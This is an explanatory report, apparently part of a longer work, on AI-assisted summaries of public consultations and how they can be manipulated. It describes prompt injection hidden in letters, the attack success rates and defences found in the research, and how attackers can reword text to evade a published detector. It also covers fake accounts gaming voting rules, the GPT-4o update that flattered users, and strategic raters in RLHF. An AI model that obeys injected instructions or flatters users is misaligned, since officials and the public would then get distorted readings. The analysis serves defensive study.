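An agency without enough staff to check summaries may want a second model to do it. DeliberationBank tested this by giving language models the same rating task as people. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, which means a model's ratings accounted for at most 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

This is a poor result for anyone hoping to automate the check, but the human ratings were noisy too. Each rating came from only one person and partly reflected that person's own opinion. If a second person with similar views would have given quite different scores, even an excellent judge couldn't reach a high correlation. DeliberationJudge reached a correlation of about 0.48 after training on thousands of human ratings, which suggests that the other models could have done somewhat better, but it doesn't show by how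 much.

A second model may be more useful for narrower checks. It can check whether a specific claim from a letter appears in the summary, or look for letters that the first model labelled "No Reason Given" even though they give one. An official can confirm each of these findings in a few seconds, but it takes longer to confirm that a summary is fair to 3,000 people. The most direct test of that is still to ask some of them.

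### Whether officials can rely on a summary

In the US, a court can strike down a rule if the summary officials relied on left out an important point from the letters. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that a rule is arbitrary if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The agency must also explain how its decision connects to the evidence. Critics of AI-assisted rulemaking object that officials can't give a genuine reason for rejecting an argument that none of them has seen. A model can write a plausible reason afterwards, but that reason played no part in the decision.

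Officials have long relied on other people's summaries. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about prices at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court said that the person who decides must consider the evidence, but it allowed competent subordinates to sift and analyse it first. A court might allow a model to do this work because the official still decides, or it might refuse because an official can question a subordinate about what she left out and hold her responsible for it.

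The objection is therefore strongest when officials see only the model's output. If a model groups 44,821 comments and officials read at least one full comment for each distinct point, they can explain their decision much as they did before. If the model drops the engineer's point and drafts the agency's reply to the rest, the official who signs the rule has no way to know that the reply is incomplete.

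### Letters that contain instructions

A sender can also cause errors on purpose through prompt injection, which means placing text in a letter so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because a model typically receives the agency's instructions and the public's letters together as text and can't reliably distinguish them. A model might therefore follow an instruction that an official would find odd and ignore.

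The instruction can be invisible to people. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics have hidden text in scientific papers to influence AI-written reviews. The same method could work on an agency that accepts attachments, because software that extracts text from a document may pick up words that don't show on the page.

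Gudiño and colleagues tested prompt injection on models that write consensus statements, which are short texts meant to express a group's shared view. They used opinions from a 2023 UK experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, in which groups of about five people gave their views on questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the work from three models to seven.

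A model first writes a statement from a group's real opinions. The researchers then replace one opinion with an attack and have the model write the statement again. A classifier, which agreed with the training labels about 98% of the time, labels each statement as supporting the proposal, opposing it or ambiguous. The misalignment rate is the share of cases in which the attack changed the label. Gudiño-Rosero counted only cases where the original statement had matched the group's majority, which left 35,521 pairs of statements on 62 questions.

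The attacks worked best where opinion was balanced. Attacks in favour of the proposal turned 79.2% of originally ambiguous statements into support, compared with 58% of those that originally opposed it. Attacks against the proposal turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. Direct orders, and claims that the group could never agree, worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. This suggests that the models were more susceptible to instructions than to bad arguments.

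In nearly all the models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than attacks that suited left-wing parties favouring independence for their part of the UK. The cause isn't clear, but the parties take sides on different questions, and statements on some questions may be easier to change.

Part of the weakness in balanced groups may come from the experiment's design. If two people support a proposal and two oppose it, replacing any one opinion with an attack leaves the other three split two to one, even if the model ignores the attack. Replacing an opinion with an ordinary one from another person would show how much of the change this imbalance explains. Even so, a small push matters most in closely divided groups, where a government also most needs a reliable reading.

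The experiment didn't measure how often an attack would succeed in a large consultation. One letter in 50,000 is a far smaller share of the input than one opinion in five, which should weaken an attack that relies on persuasion. It may weaken an instruction less, because a model can follow an instruction that appears only once. All seven models were also small, such as LLaMA 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano. A government could buy much stronger models today, so these rates are evidence that the problem exists but not an estimate of how often it would occur in current systems.

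A message can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. Wu and Saxena (2025) found in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that accurate but one-sided passages among the documents a model retrieves can shift its answer.

### What the defences fixed

Gudiño-Rosero added three defences to LLaMA 3.1 8B, one after another. First, a separate model looked for attacks and replaced each one with a note that the opinion had been deleted. Second, software reduced every remaining opinion to a stance (for, against or ambiguous) and a few bullet points written by another model, so the original wording never reached the model that wrote the statement. Third, further training rewarded that model for counting the stances and working out the majority before it wrote anything.

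| Defences in place | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Attack detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and didn't flag a single genuine opinion, yet the misalignment rate fell by a surprisingly small amount, about 10 points. Almost no attack text was left, so something else must have changed nearly half of the statements. The missing opinion is one possible cause, but Gudiño-Rosero adjusted the majority for it. The most likely explanation is that the model counts poorly, since training it to count produced the largest improvement.

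The models also often misjudged groups' positions when there was no attack. In an earlier version of the work, Gudiño and colleagues scored each opinion as 1, 0 or −1 and averaged the scores for the group. Without any attack, 63% of LLaMA's statements failed to match the group's average position, as did 56% of the Habermas Machine's. The test is harsh, because if three people support a proposal and two oppose it, an ambiguous statement counts as a failure, though many readers would call it fair. Still, the results suggest that an agency using a model this small should worry about ordinary misreading at least as much as about sabotage.

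The defences may introduce errors when there is no attack. With all three in place, about 15% of statements took a different stance from the undefended model's. The defences prevent 37.7 errors per 100 attacked groups. If all of the changes were errors, the defences would also cause 15 errors per 100 other groups, and so would do more good than harm only if attackers targeted more than about 28% of groups. Some of the changes may be corrections, which would make the defences worthwhile at a lower rate of attack. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the share of altered statements was usually below 20%, but it rose to between about 55% and 80% for groups that leaned against a proposal, with average scores near −0.5.

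The detector's 99.3% figure is also unlikely to last. The test used only attacks that people can read, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can keep rewording a letter until it passes. Gudiño-Rosero considers this a limit of any published detector. An agency could keep its detector secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether it was deleting genuine letters written as commands, such as "Ignore the consultants and build the bridge."

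An agency can limit the damage from undetected instructions by having the model label one letter at a time. A successful instruction can then change the labels only on the letter that contains it, not on the other 49,999. Ordinary software can add up the labels instead of the model. When Gudiño-Rosero gave a model a calculator instead of the training, the misalignment rate was 29.6%, so most of the benefit of training came from getting the arithmetic right.

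Labelling letters separately protects the count better than it protects the list of themes or the written summary, because the model has to read many letters together to write those two. An agency could draft themes from several random batches of letters and keep only the themes that appear in more than one batch. A single hostile letter could then spoil only its own batch. But this would also remove any theme that came from a single honest letter, so officials would need to review the rejected themes.

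## How the rule for combining opinions resists or rewards manipulation

Even after a model has labelled every letter correctly, the agency has to choose a rule for combining the opinions in them. Some rules let a person gain by misstating what she wants, and some let her gain by posing as several people. A rule that prevents one kind of cheating may not prevent the other.

### Lying once and answering many times

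Suppose a council asks five residents how much to spend on a playground, and they answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 (in thousands of pounds). The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 30. If the last resident claims to want 500, the mean rises to 120 but the median stays at 30, because it depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it.

If the council uses the median, nobody in this group can gain by lying. The resident who wants 50 is already above the middle, so giving a higher figure would not change the median. The one who wants 10 could move the median only by asking for more than 30, which would raise a budget she already thinks is too high. This holds as long as each person prefers a budget closer to her own figure.

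Now suppose the last resident truthfully answers 50 but also submits six answers of 500 under invented names. The council has 11 answers, and the sixth, which is the median, is 500. With four invented names, the median would have been 50, the highest real answer. So the median stays within the range of the real answers as long as they outnumber the fake ones, but even a minority of fakes can push it to the top of that range.

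If an agency just asks a language model what the public wants, it can't know whether the answer will behave like a mean, a median or neither. Gudiño-Rosero found that small models count poorly, so they may not follow any consistent rule. An agency can rely on the properties of the median or any other rule only if it knows that its system applies that rule.

### Two things a voting rule can't do

The median works for budgets because a budget is a single number. Most policy choices are harder to put in order. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that meet three conditions:

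- Voters rank the options, and they may rank them in any order.
- The rule picks exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance.
- At least three of the options can win, given the right ballots.

Any such rule either makes one voter a dictator, meaning that her favourite among the options that can win always wins, or sometimes lets a voter get a result she prefers by lying about her ranking.

For example, nine residents choose between a bridge, a library and a swimming pool. The option with the most first choices wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Four residents want the bridge, four want the library and one wants the pool, so the bridge wins. The resident who wants the pool prefers the library to the bridge. If she says the library is her favourite, it wins by five votes to four.

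The theorem doesn't apply to the median, which relies on limits to what people can want, or to a majority vote between two options. Drawing one ballot at random also makes honesty the best strategy, though few governments would accept the result. The theorem also doesn't establish how often lying helps. The swimmer needed to know that the others were tied, but someone answering a consultation usually doesn't know what everyone else wrote. A campaign that can predict most of the responses is better placed to benefit from lying.

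Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed a fixed set of voters. Computer scientists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by voting under extra names, and this condition is even harder to meet. A rule for yes-or-no questions that treats both answers alike and looks only at the votes must give each answer a 50% chance when there is one vote on each side. If a count of 99 to 1 gave "yes" a better chance than that, the "yes" voter in the tied case could gain by inventing 98 supporters. So if the rule is false-name-proof, it can't give 99 real people more than an even chance against one opponent.

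In 2008, Vincent Conitzer worked out which voting rules for three or more options ensure that nobody can gain by voting more than once or by staying away. These rules can respond when all voters agree which of two options is better, but otherwise they choose at random. Nobody would run a consultation this way. For the size of a majority to matter, the agency needs evidence from outside the rule, such as personhood credentials, that the votes come from different people.

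### Ten votes for 100 credits, or for 10

Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel. Everyone gets the same number of credits, say 100, to spread over several questions. Casting *v* votes on one question uses *v*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. The tenth vote alone uses 19 credits, so only someone who cares a great deal will cast it. In theory, a person who cares twice as much about a question casts about twice as many votes on it.

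False identities undermine this because the first vote from each identity takes only 1 credit. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but if she controls ten identities, she can cast one vote with each and spend only 10 credits. With *m* identities, *v* votes take *v*²/*m* credits if she divides the votes equally among them. She also gets a new allowance with every identity. If she spends all ten allowances of 100 credits on the same question, she casts 100 votes.

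A flat price per vote would remove the discount for splitting. Engineers use a similar idea in computer networks whose machines vote to agree on a value. *Fast Probabilistic Consensus with Weighted Votes* (2020) proposes giving each machine voting power in proportion to its reputation, so that an attacker doesn't automatically gain influence by creating many pseudonymous identities. Splitting one machine into ten also splits its reputation. *On asymptotic fairness in voting with greedy sampling* (2021) explains, however, that with one method of sampling the machines, the vote is fair only if the weights are strictly proportional, and that with another method even proportional weights aren't fair in general.

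This doesn't carry over easily to a consultation. Citizens have no reputation score to split, and weighting them by wealth would defeat the purpose. A flat price also wouldn't help if every new account came with another 100 credits. Quadratic voting therefore needs strong identity checks more than an ordinary vote does. Ten identities give a cheat ten times the influence of one person in an ordinary vote. Under quadratic voting, they also let her cast the same number of votes for a tenth of the credits and spend the rest on other questions.

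### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Some systems give less weight to the size of a majority and more to whether different kinds of people agree. The best known is Polis, an online discussion tool that Taiwan and other governments have used in policymaking. It works in four steps:

1. Participants write short statements about a question.
2. Other participants vote on each statement by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to one another.
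3. Software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It condenses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, then divides them into groups.
4. For each statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates.

The formula for the last step is

score = the product, over all groups *g*, of (*A*<sub>*g*</sub> + 1)/(*N*<sub>*g*</sub> + 2)

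where *N*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of people in group *g* who voted on the statement, including those who passed, and *A*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate cautious when few people have voted. If a single member of a group votes, and agrees, the estimate is 67% instead of 100%.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) uses the term "bridging hypothesis" for the idea that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. Suppose 246 people discuss a shopping street, and Polis divides them into groups of 198 and 48.

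| Statement | Agree in group of 198 | Agree in group of 48 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 189 | 4 | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Close it on Sundays only | 139 | 34 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Build a car park there | 19 | 9 | 11% | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 |

More people want to close the street completely, but the Sunday closure gets a far higher score because it has support in both groups.

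A developer who wants the car park might create 48 false accounts that vote alike and agree with it. If Polis treats them as a third group, their estimated agreement is 49/50, or 0.98. Multiplying by 0.98 lowers the car park's score from 0.02 to 0.0196. A new group cannot raise a score as long as the original groups stay the same, because the software multiplies by a number below 1.

To do better, the developer would have to place his accounts inside the existing groups by making them vote like real members on other statements. He would need 160 in the large group and 30 in the small one to raise agreement to 50% in each. Those 190 accounts would get him a score of 0.25, still only about half that of the Sunday closure.

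Blocking a statement is much easier. If the 48 accounts, which make up 16% of participants, form their own group and all disagree with the Sunday closure, their estimated agreement is 1/50, and the score drops from 0.49 to 0.0098. They can do the same to every other compromise, because voting against one statement doesn't limit their votes on the others.

Blocking can also change which statement ranks first. If the 48 accounts agree with closing the street completely, that statement scores 0.093, more than nine times the score of the Sunday closure. It would then top the list, even though one of the real groups overwhelmingly rejects it.

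The attack could work even better if it changed the grouping. The software chooses the groups from the votes, so 48 accounts that voted very differently from everyone else might cause it to put all 246 real people into one group. Complete closure would then score 0.78 × 0.98, or 0.77, and would look like a broad consensus. Manufacturing agreement is therefore hard only while the real groups remain separate. These scores are calculated, not taken from observed attacks, and whether the real groups would merge depends on how far apart they were to begin with.

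The formula is used because it gives a genuine minority of 48 people the same power to block. The software can't distinguish such a minority from a developer with 48 accounts using the votes alone. Officials have a better chance of telling them apart if they look at each group's votes as well as the final score. A group that appeared on the last day and voted identically on everything would be worth investigating.

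Other rules limit what a coordinated bloc can achieve. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) tests a method of selecting arguments for voters to read. In simulations, a fully coordinated coalition with a quarter of the electorate reduced the completeness of the selection only from 0.815 to 0.759. The coalition did the most damage when its members didn't pool their endorsements. Backing one misleading item together gave it more endorsements but left fewer items in circulation, and the method measured endorsements against everyone who voted on that side. These results apply to one family of attacks, and a coalition that can create accounts could grow beyond a quarter of the electorate.

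### An election between drafts

Polis can only rank statements that participants have written. The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator whose data Gudiño-Rosero used, writes new ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
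2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on rankings by real people, predicts from each member's paragraph how she would rank the drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines these predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The members rank several winning drafts themselves, and the Schulze method chooses one.
5. The members criticise the chosen statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the members rank those.
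6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the original experiments, the system drew 16 drafts at a time and kept the predicted winner. It did this four times, so the members had four statements to rank.

Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and revised statements did better than first versions. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones tended to give minorities extra weight. The findings held up in a demographically representative UK sample. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to its success. These results come from groups of up to five people, which a human mediator can still handle.

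The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to another, so there is no obvious winner.

The method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, measured by the votes for the winning side. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, and C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A beats B directly with a strength of 6, and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and statement A wins.

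Rankings limit exaggeration for much the same reason as the median does. However strongly a member dislikes a statement, the lowest she can rank it is last. Tessler and colleagues note that systems that add up strengths of preference may be easier for people to exploit by overstating their feelings.

A ranking can still be dishonest, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the Schulze method too. In the simulated election, the second model predicts each member's ranking from her written opinion, so she could write a more extreme opinion than she holds to get the ranking she wants. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere opinions and that people may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They call for further research on what a strategic participant would do.

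False accounts are a simpler threat because the rule follows majorities. Three false members in a group of five can decide every pairwise comparison. The threat matters more if governments use the system for large groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the results within ten clusters of ten tables, and then combining the clusters.

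Suppose 1,000 accounts are divided into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten accounts at each table, and a majority decides at each level. An attacker could control the result with six accounts at each of six tables in each of six clusters. That is 216 accounts, less than half the number needed in a single vote, but they would have to be at the right tables. If the organisers assigned seats at random, 216 false accounts would have a majority at only about one table in 100. Random seating is therefore a simple defence, though it wouldn't help against someone who controlled most of the accounts.

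### Who writes the drafts, and who is worst off

Voting on drafts protects people only if at least one draft is worth voting for. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that systems like the Habermas Machine let the model control the agenda. If bias or a prompt injection keeps a compromise out of the drafts, no voting rule can select it.

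Their alternative applies a fairness rule while the model is writing. At each step, the system estimates how well each of several possible next words would suit every participant. To produce a single consensus statement, it searches for the text that is best for the least satisfied participant. In their tests, the least satisfied participant did better than under the Habermas Machine.

A rule that protects the least satisfied person gives great power to anyone who can pretend to be that person. Suppose four people rate statement A at 7, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10, and all rate statement B at 4. The rule picks the statement with the higher lowest rating, so A wins by 6 to 4. Then a fake fifth participant rates A at 0 and B at 10. A's lowest rating falls to 0 while B's stays at 4, so B wins, although all four real people prefer A. One fake account would have the same effect if a million real people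 had given similar ratings. In Blair and Larson's system, the attacker would have to write an opinion that led the model to infer such extreme preferences. That is harder than typing a 0, but it doesn't require a second account.

### A guaranteed place on a list of five

A single consensus statement may hide real disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the public.

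With *n* people and *k* statements on the list, the process makes a guarantee to any group of at least *n*/*k* members. If there is some statement that every member would rate at a certain level or higher, at least one member will be matched with a statement she rates at that level or higher. The other members may be matched with statements they rate lower.

To make a list of five, a language model reads everyone's answers and looks for a statement that suits a fifth of the people, aiming to make the lowest rating in that fifth as high as possible. The model also predicts how each person would rate the statement. The software matches the statement to the fifth who like it most, sets those people aside and repeats the process with everyone else until it has five statements.

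The researchers tried this with 100 US residents' views on abortion, then showed the resulting statements to another 100 people. Of these, 84 said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five statements, the figure was 78. So much of the result is probably due to the model itself, and the main benefit of the more elaborate process is its guarantee. That guarantee assumes the model answers perfectly, but in tests its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

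False accounts affect the guarantee even if the model is perfect. With 1,000 people and five statements, the threshold is 200, so a cohesive group of 240 qualifies for the guarantee. If someone adds 250 false accounts, there appear to be 1,250 participants and the threshold rises to 250. The false accounts now qualify as a group and the real group of 240 does not, though it may still get a good statement.

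In this example, the attack needs at least 250 false accounts. A false group of size *f* qualifies when *f* is at least (*n* + *f*)/*k*, which means *f* must be at least *n*/(*k* − 1). The minimum would be 112 accounts with a list of ten statements and 1,000 with a list of two. A longer list protects smaller real minorities, but it also reduces the number of false accounts needed to fabricate a minority.

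The guarantee may even help false accounts more than real people, because it protects only groups whose members can agree on a statement. An operator can give 250 accounts exactly the same opinion, while 240 real opponents of a plan may have several different reasons for opposing it.

Fish and colleagues say the process needs protection against malicious input before anyone uses it for important decisions. They also suggest a check in which participants vote on the finished list alongside statements written by other participants. The government would adopt the list only if the votes revealed no large group whose views were missing from it. The vote would be a good test of whether the model's list represented the participants, but it wouldn't expose false accounts. The 250 accounts could vote as if their views were missing and so block a list that was fair to everyone else.

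The threshold matters less in a version with finer shares. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the list's total length and give a group of *x* people out of *n* control over *x*/*n* of it. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the text should represent the nine. A weaker rule could misleadingly give both opinions equal space.

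Proportional length also limits what an attacker can gain. Suppose 1,000 real people share a 100-word list of statements. An attacker with 112 accounts acting together can claim a ten-word statement, but the other 90 words remain for everyone else. Under the weaker rule, the same accounts might take up half of the list. Boehmer and colleagues also show that if the model makes mistakes, the guarantee weakens gradually, so a group has to be somewhat larger before the rule protects it. A false group would also have to be larger, but an operator can add accounts more easily than a real minority can find members.

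### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) also considers how to choose one statement, but tries to protect minorities from the majority. It criticises the Schulze method because even a slight majority can impose a statement that the minority hates. In the paper's example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult to the neutral drafts, the Schulze method selects the insult.

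Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives each group a right to block statements in proportion to its size. Informally, a group with 30% of the people can block a statement if its members agree on 70% of the alternatives that they all like better. The core is the set of statements that no group can block. With *n* people and *m* statements, a group of *x* people who rank the statements identically can veto its bottom

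⌈*xm*/*n*⌉ − 1

statements, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. If 100 people consider ten statements, a united minority of 31 can therefore veto the three it likes least.

Suppose an operator now adds 26 false accounts that all rank the statements the same way. With 126 apparent participants, the real minority can veto only two statements, so it can no longer block the one it ranks third from the bottom. The false accounts can also veto two. The operator can have them all put the two compromises that most real people would have accepted at the bottom of their rankings, which removes both.

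The same operator would still have less power under the proportional veto core than on Polis, where a false group with 16% of the accounts could block every compromise. Under the proportional veto core, a group of that size can veto at most about 16% of the statements, so if there are many acceptable compromises, some will survive. The limit also applies to real minorities, so this rule protects them less than Polis does.

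Chooi and colleagues also give a practical way to find a statement close to the core. The software draws a person at random, removes the statement she likes least, and repeats this until one is left. The number of draws needed depends on the accuracy the organisers want, not on the size of the population. In the example with 26 false accounts, the operator of those accounts would make about one in five of the removals.

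The researchers tested several rules on simulated people. For each of six topics, a language model played 100 personas, who ranked 100 statements, but the researchers gave the rules only 20 personas' rankings of 20 statements. They then measured how far each winning statement was from the core for all 100 personas, where 0 means that nobody's veto was ignored. On abortion, a rule based on vetoes averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method averaged 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first choices averaged 0.087, which was worse than picking a statement at random (0.061).

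When a GPT model wrote the common-ground statement itself, it did well on abortion if the personas were politically mixed, with averages between 0.003 and 0.010. When all the personas were conservative, the average was 0.28 if the model was given only the topic and 0.11 if it was given descriptions of the people. The veto-based rule stayed near 0.001. A statement that a model writes on its own may therefore suit the general population better than the people who took part, which is a good reason to use an explicit rule. The tests didn't include false accounts, and the simulated people ranked the statements honestly.

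The proportional veto core can also be manipulated by adding statements, because each group can veto only a share of them. Suppose the original ten include one that the real minority of 31 finds intolerable, and someone submits ten slightly reworded copies of it. There are now 20 statements, and the minority can veto six. That leaves five of the 11 versions it can't veto, even if nobody has created a false account to vote with. The Schulze method handles exact copies better, because adding them doesn't change whether the original idea wins, though near-copies can still affect the result.

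An agency could prevent this by writing the list of statements itself or having a model generate it. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest a model chosen or trained to be neutral. In their experiment, each statement came from one of the simulated participants. In a real consultation, that method would give an operator with 26 false accounts a share of the statements as well as the vetoes. A neutral model would avoid this, but whoever chose the model would influence which statements the public could veto.

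## When public feedback changes the model itself

The public influences AI models before a consultation begins, whereas a letter sent to the consultation doesn't normally change the model that labels or summarises it. People rate chatbots' answers, some help companies write rules for their models, and what people publish online may become text that a model learns from or looks up. A mistake at this stage can affect everything the model later does, including how it handles letters to an agency from people who had no part in the mistake.

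### How ratings become behaviour

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, it answers many prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

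Some of the scores come from people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like this:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Software fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, to their choices. It typically assumes that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability e^(*r*<sub>A</sub>)/(e^(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + e^(*r*<sub>B</sub>)).
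3. The reward model scores new answers, and training pushes the language model towards the ones that score well.

If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the formula gives the blunt answer a score that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. A model that only maximised the score would be blunt every time, and the 40% who prefer a gentle answer would never get one. Developers limit how far training can move the model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

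Training on public feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce all its output. The same weights are used for every subject, so ratings on one subject can change the model's answers on others. If thousands of people reward a chatbot for praising their poems, it may also become more agreeable when they ask about taxes. An agency that later uses the model can tell it to be neutral, but usually can't find out which ratings shaped the model or undo their effects.

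### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day.

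The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes such as those to memory and the use of newer training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

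A small change in how much each training signal counts can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 35% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.705. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.735 to 0.71, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Several changes that each look harmless could, when combined, change which answer training favours.

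As far as anyone knows, nobody organised this or lied. Users could honestly give a thumbs-up to answers they liked, and the combined ratings still rewarded the wrong thing, because people can like an answer that doesn't serve them well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but more ratings wouldn't have helped, because they would only have measured more precisely what people like in the moment.

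The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the figures looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for flattery, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures are good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

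The episode doesn't show that user ratings have distorted a policy decision. People were rating answers in their own conversations, and OpenAI didn't examine how the update summarised other people's opinions. If an official used a model like this to read consultation responses, it would probably worsen the problem Aida raised, that a model may flatter its user.

A simpler risk is also that a developer could update an agency's chatbot halfway through a consultation, so that different models process the early and late letters. The agency can avoid this by using one fixed version until the consultation ends, if the developer offers one.

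### What one dishonest rater can do

A person who wants to steer a model could choose her ratings strategically. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out mathematically how much influence this would give her.

In this setting, *k* raters each compare *n* pairs of answers. Each rater values an answer by adding up its measurable features, using her own weights. The training method estimates these weights from her choices, then looks for the behaviour that gives raters the highest average value. A dishonest rater chooses as if her weights were different. The method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by doing this, whatever the others do.

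In one of the paper's examples, two raters judge two possible answers. Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A. But if Ann rates as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, A seems worthless to her. Its total drops to 0.5, while B's stays at 0.75, so the model learns to give B. Ann now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets 0 instead of 0.5.

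The damage can be greater with more raters. The researchers prove that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case leave the group with almost none of the value it could have had, even with unlimited data. She does this by faking a strong preference about something that no rater cares about, such as whether an answer opens with a greeting. Nothing in the honest raters' feedback offsets this fake preference. If the answers she really wants also tend to open with greetings, the method will favour those answers.

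Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite research showing that standard training implicitly combines preferences by the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for each alternative a person ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If the three who prefer A falsely rank B last, A wins because it still has 6 points, while C has 5 and B drops to 4.

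Making a method strategyproof can worsen its results. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the researchers show that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With *k* raters, it may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, which that rater values at 1 and the others value at 0, while all ten value a compromise at 0.99. A method that follows one rater produces an average of 0.1 instead of 0.99. This is a worst case, and following any one rater would do little harm if the raters mostly agreed.

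The researchers get around this limit by also assuming that the model can vary every feature independently, so that it could be warmer without being less detailed. Ann's lie worked partly because the choice between A and B tied warmth to detail. Their method takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature, which limits exaggeration just as it did with the playground budget. Because the method can only estimate the weights, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

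Under this assumption, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible has two parts, which grow with √(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *k* is the number of raters. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first part by about 30% but doubles the second, unless each rater makes four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. These are upper limits, so the method may do much better in practice.

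The paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains proofs and no experiments with real raters. It assumes that values are simple weighted sums and that the raters are a fixed group who represent the public. Someone with hundreds of accounts violates the last assumption. Companies can choose and monitor the raters they pay, but anyone with an account can press a feedback button. Feedback buttons therefore seem the easier target, although the paper doesn't document a case in which raters manipulated a commercial model.

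### Asking 1,000 people to write the rules

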